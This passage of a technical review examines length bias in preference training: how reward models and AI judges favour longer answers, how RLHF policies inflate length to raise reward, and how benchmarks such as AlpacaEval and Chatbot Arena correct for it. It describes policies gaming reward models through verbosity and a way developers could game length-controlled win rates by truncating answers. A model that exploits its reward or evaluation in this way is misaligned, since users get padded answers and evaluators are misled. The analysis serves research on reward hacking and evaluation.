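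The tests show that desirability and information mass each matter, but the claim that they add up to quality is an assumption. More information isn't always better, either. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers of set lengths as references for AdapAlpaca, a length-matched benchmark. Its answers of 600 to 800 words won 71% of comparisons, and those of 800 to 1,000 words won 67%. They also describe a question about whether a tweet was offensive, where GPT-4 voted for an answer of well over 500 words and people voted for the shorter one. They say the long answer won because its length raised its information mass. If so, information mass includes material that the reader had no use for, and a judge that rewards it is rewarding verbosity.

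### Where the lean comes from

Hu and colleagues argue that length bias arises because the people who label preference data favour detailed answers, and the reward model learns from their choices to reward length itself. The evidence is better for the claim about the reward model than for the claim about people. People did favour detail in their study, but the rewriting votes suggest that human raters don't favour length when it adds little.

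Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs on which their four reward models had trained. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could learn to reward both features from these labels. Length is different, because its correlation with the labels was about the same in the training pairs as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter text. This agrees with the mean lengths in the previous section, where Skywork's chosen responses were 12% shorter than the rejected ones. The reward models still picked the longer rewrite 60.1% of the time.

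Across all five features, the correlation with human labels on the rewritten pairs averaged −0.12, and the correlation with a reward model's choices averaged +0.36. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this compares the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs. On average, people mildly disliked the features that the models liked. This was not true of every feature. The reward models chose list-formatted versions 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much. For length alone, a skew of p corresponds to a correlation of 2p − 1 if each pair counts only as longer or shorter, with the order balanced. That gives about −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the reward models, so the signs are opposite for length too. The published correlations use differences in token counts, so they needn't match these figures.

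If the training labels didn't favour length, the reward models' preference for it must have another explanation. They may have learned mostly from a few pairs in which the longer response won, as Singhal and colleagues found with other datasets. The language models they were built from may have picked up the preference in earlier training. Or the reward models may have scored the rewritten answers higher for their added facts and not for their length. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations. The study describes the Skywork labels as human, but the collection combines several sources, including OffsetBias, a dataset meant to make evaluators less biased, so the labels may not reflect what ordinary raters would choose.

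Retraining showed that labels can at least shift reward models' preference for length. The researchers took pairs from the Skywork data, had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the winner. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models' length skew fell by 15.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 29.7. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. A model fine-tuned on length, jargon and vagueness together ended with a length skew of 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for humans.

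Miscalibration on length fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a drop of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there may have been no improvement at all. The calculation treats the choices before and after retraining as separate samples, and a paired comparison might give a narrower interval. For skew to fall by 15.2 points and miscalibration by 3.4, the net switches towards the shorter version must have matched the human majority in 9.3% of pairs and gone against it in 5.9%. About 61% of the net switches therefore matched the majority. Switching pairs at random would have matched it about 66% of the time, because people preferred the shorter version that often. On these numbers, the retrained models learned to favour short answers in general and got no better at recognising padding.

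Human labels look the least likely of the three possible sources to contain a preference for length without added content. Labels from judge models can contain this preference, depending on the judge and the prompt. For the same pairs, labels from Llama 3.3-70B would strongly favor longer text, while those from Claude Sonnet 4 would favor it little or not at all. The Skywork result is the best evidence that reward models can also learn the preference from labels that don't favor length overall. However, that result rests on 89 pairs, and a skew of 60.1% is barely distinguishable from an even split. The 26-point gap between the reward models and people is much harder to dismiss.

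The evidence on human raters is also limited, because no experiment here tested people under the usual conditions for labelling training data. The Prolific voters saw two versions of one answer side by side and had to explain their choice, which makes padding easy to spot. Labellers usually compare two different answers, and may assume the longer one is more thorough without checking.

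## How much of the training gain is length

Preference training raises both the reward model's score and the win rate over the SFT model, and longer answers could explain either gain. Singhal and colleagues measured how much length contributed to each. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gives the usual reading of their results, that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. The experiments support that reading better for the reward than for the win rate.

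The setup was small even for 2023. The policies and reward models were versions of Llama-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The researchers ran RLHF against their WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models for 150 to 200 steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time.

### Gains within and between lengths

To split the rise in reward, they took answers from the SFT model and the trained model and sorted them into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bucket are about equally long, so if the trained model scores higher there, the reason must be something other than length. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences:

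non-length reward gain = Σ w_b · ( trained model's mean reward in b − SFT model's mean reward in b )

where w_b is the share of all answers, from both models together, that fall in bucket b.

Suppose there are only two buckets, short and long, and the SFT model's short answers score 0 on average while its long answers score 1. Training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% and adds 0.1 to the average reward in each bucket. The overall average then rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.9. Of this 0.7 gain, 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often and 0.1 comes from the higher reward within each bucket.

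| Dataset | Length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is the most striking but also the least reliable, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. Even these figures are rough, since the paper gives the total gain of that WebGPT run as 0.20 in one table, while the rewards in another imply 0.39.

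Bucket width also affects the estimate of the non-length gain. On WebGPT, the reward rose by about 0.8 over 130 extra tokens, or roughly 0.006 per token. If the trained model's answers were three or four tokens longer than the SFT model's within the shared buckets, that alone would account for the 0.02, and the true non-length gain could be zero.

On Stack, generation stopped at 256 tokens and the SFT model's answers already averaged 203, so there was little room to gain by writing more. Singhal and colleagues suggest this as one reason why a larger share of Stack's gain came from something other than length. The other reason they suggest is that technical questions may depend more on features besides length.

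A more basic limitation is that the measure uses the reward model's own scores, so it counts an improvement only if the reward model can detect it. WebGPT's reward model agreed with just 61.5% of held-out labels, and the policy might have become more accurate without its score rising. If an answer grows because it now includes a missing step, the measure counts the gain as length, although a reader would call the answer better. The non-length share therefore describes how the policy raised its score, but doesn't measure whether the extra text was worth reading.

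In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted reward against length on Anthropic HH for 4,000 answers from an SFT model, and found that reward rose with length. They call the correlation strong, but their coefficients for three models are only 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18. At 0.39, length accounts for about 15% of the variation in reward.

Those coefficients also don't predict how much RLHF lengthened the answers. BLOOMZ, which had the highest correlation, wrote answers 2% longer after training, while Alpaca, which had the lowest, wrote answers 34% longer. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a weak correlation evidently doesn't prevent answers from getting much longer. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the increase in length depends on how much reward each extra token brings relative to β, which a correlation doesn't measure.

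### Training on length alone

The best-known experiment in the paper throws the reward model away. Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that looks only at the length of an answer:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 100-token answer to a WebGPT question earns a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns 1, regardless of content. The reward falls as answers grow longer than the target.

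As a control without training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. They also ran the length-only training without a KL penalty. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, a panel of 12 built on OpenAI models, judged each method's answers against the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

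| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The standard error of each win rate is about 2.2 points, so the differences between the first two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. This error also makes it less certain that length recovers most of the gain. On WebGPT, the length-only reward could have recovered all of the gain or less than half.

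On Stack, longer answers alone seem to be enough to explain the gain. Every method, including the one that only picked the longest sample, produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57 to 59% of comparisons. Length alone can't explain the results on WebGPT and RLCD. The longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained model's answer but won less often (48% against 56% on WebGPT, and 52% against 64% on RLCD). Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer and less successful.

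Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. The SFT model would rarely write repetitive filler, so filler incurs a large penalty. The model can reach the target length with the smallest penalty by adding the kind of description that the SFT model sometimes writes. If so, a reward for length also adds content. A small experiment by Shen and colleagues on Reddit summaries is consistent with this. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with a KL penalty and 220 without one, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter set, which had a win rate of 58%.

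These comparisons are also some evidence against the judges sharing the reward model's bias towards length. Judges who liked any long text would have preferred the longest of eight answers on every dataset, but these judges clearly preferred it only on Stack. They could still have favoured detail that no reader needed.

This experiment does not show that the reward model's gain is mostly length, because a crude reward can match a reward model's results without being what the reward model learned. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is an old machine translation measure that counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer and penalises answers that are too short. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU, and to 45.9 with a reward model. By the same logic, most of the reward model's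 gain would be word overlap. The gain can hardly be both mostly length and mostly word overlap, unless rewarding length and rewarding overlap produce the same improvement in different ways.

Chang and colleagues also trained models with a random reward, a control that the length experiment lacked. Qwen2.5-7B stayed almost unchanged at 35.3, and Qwen2.5-3B fell from 30.1 to 25.8. In their setting, further training did not help unless the reward carried some information. Without a similar run on Llama-7B, it is unclear how much of the 56% on WebGPT came from rewarding length and how much from PPO training itself.

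Shen and colleagues' results provide a second near-test of length-only training. They built a small reward model and gave it deliberately noisy text so that it would learn simple cues such as length. Alpaca trained on this reward wrote answers about as long as those of Alpaca after ordinary RLHF (684 versus 689, probably in characters). On HH, its score from the ordinary LLaMA-based reward model rose 79% as much as it did with ordinary RLHF. But on another reward model, built on GPT-J, training on simple cues lowered the score from the SFT model's 0.191 to 0.148, while ordinary RLHF raised it to 0.241. Since the two trained policies wrote equally long answers, ordinary RLHF must have improved something besides length, as measured by the GPT-J-based model.

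### Holding length down during RLHF

If a reward model pays for length, perhaps RLHF can still find other ways to raise the reward when length is harder to use. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes:

- They tripled the KL penalty, raising β from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They added (1 − length/N) · σ to the reward, where N is roughly the SFT model's average length and σ is the typical spread of rewards. Answers longer than N lose reward and shorter ones gain it.
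- They dropped outputs more than 24 tokens longer than N, so that training never encouraged them.
- They rescaled the rewards, using a running mean and standard deviation, to keep training steady.

The next table gives the average length in tokens, with the win rate against ordinary RLHF in brackets. A run counts as failed if its reward didn't rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
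|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary RLHF | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Long outputs dropped | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |

In all eight runs that worked, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was lower than with ordinary RLHF. Tripling β was unlikely to remove the incentive to write longer answers. On WebGPT, 100 extra tokens add 0.6 to the reward, at 0.006 per token. With β at 0.04, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^15, or more than three million. With β at 0.12, the factor is still about 150. A few hundred training steps stop far short of either optimum, but the incentive remains strong.

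In the rescaled WebGPT run, answers averaged 128 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the 230-token answers of ordinary RLHF 49% of the time. The extra tokens, about a hundred per answer, had raised the reward by 0.30 but made no measurable difference to the judges. PPO may not have learned to seek all of that extra length. Training outputs on WebGPT stopped at 156 tokens, so no answer longer than that earned a reward. The policy seems to have learned to continue writing, and the limit at test time was higher. Length explains nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT, but most of the extra length contributed little to the gain in win rate.

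The four failures are harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues think the reward had no other way to rise once length was blocked, and they take the failures as further evidence of how much PPO depends on length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. When a length penalty is added to the reward, the policy can raise the total by writing less, whatever this does to the answer. Li, Lou and colleagues found that every strength of added penalty they tried lowered the reward for the task itself. This could account for the two failed runs with a length penalty, but it doesn't apply to the two where the researchers dropped long outputs.

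Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues describe a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons for harmlessness. Its rewards had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless. With only the preferences changed, PPO did not make answers longer. DPO, which doesn't use PPO, still lengthened answers on all three original datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. These results make the learned preference a much more likely cause of the added length than PPO.

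These results don't establish that the preference came from labels that favoured longer answers. Balancing the pairs by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD. The 2025 paper *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a correlation of 0.53 for a standard reward model, which it says arose without an explicit preference for length in the training data. It attributes the correlation to the Bradley–Terry training objective, which it says makes models pick up simple patterns too readily. That is plausible, although some of the correlation could also come from longer answers being better.

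### Newer models and better rewards

Larger reward models might rely less on length. Singhal and colleagues tested this only up to 13 billion parameters, where the accuracy of their reward models barely improved. The experiment by Li and colleagues better reflects current practice. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, without its reasoning mode, against a Skywork reward model released in 2025. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

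They ran GRPO in its ordinary form and again with this rescaled reward:

rescaled reward = reward / ( 1 + α · length / average length in the group )

Because the length term multiplies the reward instead of adding to it, a short answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that use judge models. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user prompts, and its scores here are not adjusted for length. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

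| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before RLHF | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before RLHF | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

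Ordinary training still doubled the length of answers on both benchmarks, but the gain no longer depends on longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model improved by 13.4 points with 1,172 extra tokens under ordinary training, and by 15.6 points with seven extra tokens under the rescaled reward. In the 2023 experiments, every attempt to limit length lowered the reward somewhat. The difference seems to be partly due to the form of the penalty. In chat training, Li and colleagues also subtracted a length penalty only from answers whose reward passed a threshold, and the reward ended up below that of ordinary GRPO at every threshold they tried. The stronger starting models and the better reward model may also have helped.

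Length may still account for much of the gain in the ordinary runs. The 4B model gained 19.2 points on Arena-Hard but lost 6.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The benchmarks use different prompts, so subtracting one change from the other would be meaningless, but a real improvement of that size should still have appeared after adjusting for length. With the same prompts and reward model, the same starting model reached the same Arena-Hard score whether its answers became much longer or only slightly longer. The share of the RLHF gain due to length therefore depends on the run.

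Shen and colleagues had already come close to this result in 2023. When they trained Alpaca against a reward model designed to leave out length, its answers to HH prompts grew by 73 characters, compared with 176 under ordinary RLHF. As measured by the ordinary LLaMA-based reward model, these answers still achieved 98% of the gain from ordinary RLHF. Human judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

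The Skywork model that Li and colleagues used doubled the length of chat answers, although *One Bias After Another* found that the same model was among those that penalised verbose mathematics solutions. A policy can lengthen a chat answer in many more ways than a mathematics solution, and some of those ways add information.

Gains that come with longer answers can also remain after adjusting for length. *GIFT* (2025) compares GRPO with a new training method that combines it with ideas from DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new method produced answers of 4,291 tokens, against 2,203 for GRPO, even though it divided each reward by the square root of the answer's length. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.8%, against 35.3% for GRPO. The 32B version showed the same pattern.

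Training with a length penalty doesn't cleanly measure how much length contributed either. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the same Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they increased the penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. RLHF without the penalty had left both at their starting levels. Shortening answers by 34 tokens doesn't by itself explain the drop in accuracy, so the penalty must have changed other behaviour as well. The lower win rates in the 2023 runs with a length penalty or a stronger KL penalty may partly reflect similar damage, in which case they overstate how much of the original gain came from length.

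## Length-controlled evaluation and the verbosity of released models

Limiting length during training changes the model. It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and adjust the evaluation afterwards, by estimating how often its answers would win if they were no longer than the competing models' answers. This works for any model whose answers can be collected, including commercial models whose training is secret.

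### An early test on summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) controlled for length in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before ChatGPT appeared. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons, a reward model and PPO. To limit the effect of length on quality, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. Preference training still made the models' summaries longer.

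"Learning to summarize from human feedback" separated length from quality by fitting a logistic regression to the human choices. The inputs were the models that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. Controlling for length lowered the preference-trained models' win rate against the human-written summaries by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons. At that size, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained model and the SFT model.

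That share depends on how much extra length raises the score, which varied from model to model. In a second test, human raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The SFT model's summaries averaged 4.41 points and 127 characters, while the preference-trained model's averaged 5.25 points and 175 characters. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that 100 more characters would add 0.38 points to the SFT model's score but 0.87 to the preference-trained model's. The 48 extra characters therefore account for 22% of the gain at the first rate and half at the second. If preference training taught the model to use extra words better, no single correction for length fits both models.

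Raters saw the most improvement in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included, and a longer summary can cover more. The researchers call the choice of how to balance brevity and coverage arbitrary, so the third of the gap they attribute to length isn't necessarily due to padding.

The larger reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. Human editors improved some of the summaries, and other people compared each edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model and people both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model 66%.

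### Removing length from AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues applied a similar regression to AlpacaEval, whose judge at the time was GPT-4 Turbo. Their model of the judge's choices is

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid( M + φ · tanh(d / s) + I )

M is the overall difference in strength between the tested model and the baseline, and I allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The middle term accounts for length. In it, d is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ sets how strongly length affects the choice. The tanh function reduces the effect of large differences, so the second standard deviation of extra length adds much less than the first. An answer one standard deviation longer gets a value of 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96.

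The length-controlled win rate drops the middle term and averages the remaining predictions over all the instructions. For example, suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in log-odds. If φ is 0.525 and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.525 × 0.76 = 0.40. Removing it leaves 0.005, a win rate of about 50%. A model that looked clearly better than the baseline now looks level with it. (The real calculation does this separately for each instruction.)

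To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told models either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information. The table lists each model's raw win rate, then its length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Told to be concise | Normal prompt | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
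| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, with no change to its training. A large effect of length on a win rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence about preference data. Length control reduces the range to about 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo and almost removes it for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 the range only falls from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model prompted to be brief can leave out things the user needed.

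Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The comparison covers 38 models and the p-value for the improvement is 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The Arena votes in this comparison were not adjusted for length. If the improvement is real, it is probably because GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers more than Arena users did, though the users may also have favoured them somewhat.

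Proprietary models with shorter answers gained most from the change. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, from 15.8% to 30.2%, with answers averaging 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO, with answers of 2,616 characters, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say the biggest losses were among open models that had been through RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited AlpacaEval's bias. But preference training can't be the whole story. The proprietary models had been through it too, and Guanaco-13B, whose developers trained it only to imitate example answers, fell 12 places. (Scores near the bottom of the table are so close together that losing half a point was enough.)

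The adjustment also has a technical weakness. The regression estimates φ separately for each model, from how the judge's choices vary with length across that model's answers. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term hardly varies, and the regression can't distinguish the effect of length from the model's overall strength. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on φ, so that in such cases the regression attributes most of the combined effect to the model term.

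Without the penalty, developers could easily cheat by cutting every answer to a few characters except the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is a regression's prediction of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Because the short answers always lose, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate. When the researchers cut GPT-4's answers this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, and the length-controlled one was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

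### References of matched length

Hu and colleagues avoid this prediction by giving the judge answers of similar length. For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band.

They also collected human judgements with both kinds of reference, so both methods can be checked. The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The "quality" prompt asked for detail, relevance and logical order.

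| Prompt | People, standard references | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched references | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled figures with the first column and find large errors, including 24 points for concise answers. That is a harsh test, because the first column comes from people who saw answers of different lengths, while the controlled figures are meant to describe answers of equal length. Compared with the third column, which is a fairer standard, the controlled figures are about six points too high for concise answers and two points too low for detailed ones.

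For the quality prompt, the length control seems to have removed some real improvement along with the length. People preferred this prompt's answers 58.9% of the time even at matched lengths, but its length-controlled win rate is 49.4%, about what we would expect if the prompt had made no difference.

Length matching also has problems. Each band is 200 words wide, so a 40-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference, which may partly explain why concise answers kept losing. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length can change its quality. GPT-4 has to write a reference of 800 to 1,000 words even when two sentences would answer the question.

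One study measured how much of DPO's benefit depends on length by using AdapAlpaca to compare Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, before and after DPO.

| Size | Words per answer | AlpacaEval, uncontrolled | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

DPO made answers about 40% longer and improved the win rate on both benchmarks. Measured in percentage points, 68 to 84% of the gain remains at matched lengths. But win rates this low are compressed towards zero, and in log-odds only 53 to 67% of the gain remains. Length therefore accounts for between a sixth and nearly half of the gain, depending on the model and the scale. These shares are rough, because the gains on the two benchmarks differ by only about 1.5 points at each size, and the standard error of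 a win rate of 8% on 805 instructions is about one point.

### Adjusting the votes on Chatbot Arena

The same method works on human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control" for Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group, ran at the time. Arena scores come from a Bradley–Terry model in which each chatbot has a strength. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is a normalised version of

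(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count much more when the responses have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a response one standard deviation longer relative to its opponent wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, so a large part of the apparent preference for lists is associated with longer responses.

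The effect on the rankings is less simple. The table gives the ranks of four models without length control and under three versions of it.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini by only two places each, while controlling for formatting alone moved them by eight and five places respectively. A large coefficient means that length often affects a vote, but how far a model moves also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' answers, and these two models differed more in formatting than in length. ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version.

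Voters' preference for longer answers has been steady. In an April 2025 post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression and got a length coefficient of 0.238. That July, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time.

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control to rank models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records one exception, the leaderboard for models that search the web, which went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. No entry up to late October 2026 removes style control from the text leaderboard. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections of the same type for battles that start inside an ordinary chat. They adjust for a preference for the response on the left and for an advantage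 to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Other leaderboards have also adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

### When length carries something useful

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, and gives the example of a reasoning question. An answer that works through the steps is longer and more likely to be right. If the regression has a term for length but none for showing the steps, the length coefficient includes the effects of both.

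Controlling for length can hide a real improvement. Suppose readers care only about useful facts, not length, and each fact takes 40 words and adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. Preference training teaches a model to include two more facts, so its answers grow by 80 words and its win rate rises from 50% to 60%. If facts and words always rise together in the data, the regression attributes the whole 0.4 increase in log-odds to length, and the controlled win rate is still 50%.

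The error can also go the other way. If a model rambles on questions it can't answer, its longest answers will often lose because they are wrong. This makes the judge's preference for length look weaker than it is, so the estimated φ is too low and the control leaves some of the bias in place. A length-controlled win rate can therefore overstate or understate the quality of a model's answers.

Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show why a model writes long answers, because the regression uses only finished answers and the choices between them. A model might have learned to write at length from example answers, from preference pairs or from the length-only reward in the previous section, or it might be following a system prompt. Identical answers would get the same controlled score in each case.

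These methods give good support to the last step in the chain of claims about preference data, that evaluators tend to favour longer answers. They also count against the strongest version of the claim, that preference training only makes answers longer. After controlling for length, about two thirds of the gain remained in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and more than half in Tülu 2's answers.

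### Excess length in current assistants

None of these scores measures how much unnecessary text a user has to read. Borisov and colleagues measured this directly in January 2026 with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. Sixty of them contain no clear request, such as a row of smileys or the number 42. Another 126 ask for a simple fact, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a command. The researchers wrote a shortest sufficient answer to each prompt, and a response's score is

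excess = max( 0, characters in the response − characters in the shortest sufficient answer )

A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median excess in the three categories. The table gives ten of the 76 entries.

| Model | YapIndex | No clear request | Facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
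| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 343 | 139 | 232 | 658 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The wordiest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, added about 60 times as much as the tersest. It is a relative of the model that OpenAI called "often excessively verbose" when it launched ChatGPT. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than one time in ten. Among OpenAI's models, verbosity rose from 51 for GPT-4 to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2.

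Models also differ in where they add text. GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters to a factual answer but 273 when there was no clear request. GPT-4o was concise on both but added nearly 400 characters to a line of code. These models seem more likely to have learned what kind of elaboration suits each type of request, sometimes badly, than to have simply learned that longer is better, which would probably have made them wordy almost everywhere. When Gemini 3 Flash received only "42", for example, it explained the number's significance in Douglas Adams, chemistry, rainbows and baseball.

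Reasoning mode can also change how verbose a model is. Borisov and colleagues ran some models with it on and off, counting only the visible answer. Turning it on cut DeepSeek V3.2's YapIndex from 426 to 215, raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800, and barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's.

YapBench is a strict test. If the shortest sufficient answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0", then "0°C" counts as too long. The benchmark also has no prompts that need a long answer, so a model could score well by always being terse. YapBench queried the models without a system prompt, so the scores may not match what people see in the companies' apps. The table covers assistants from late 2025, so it omits Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which Arena's text leaderboard had added by the end of September 2026.

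### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

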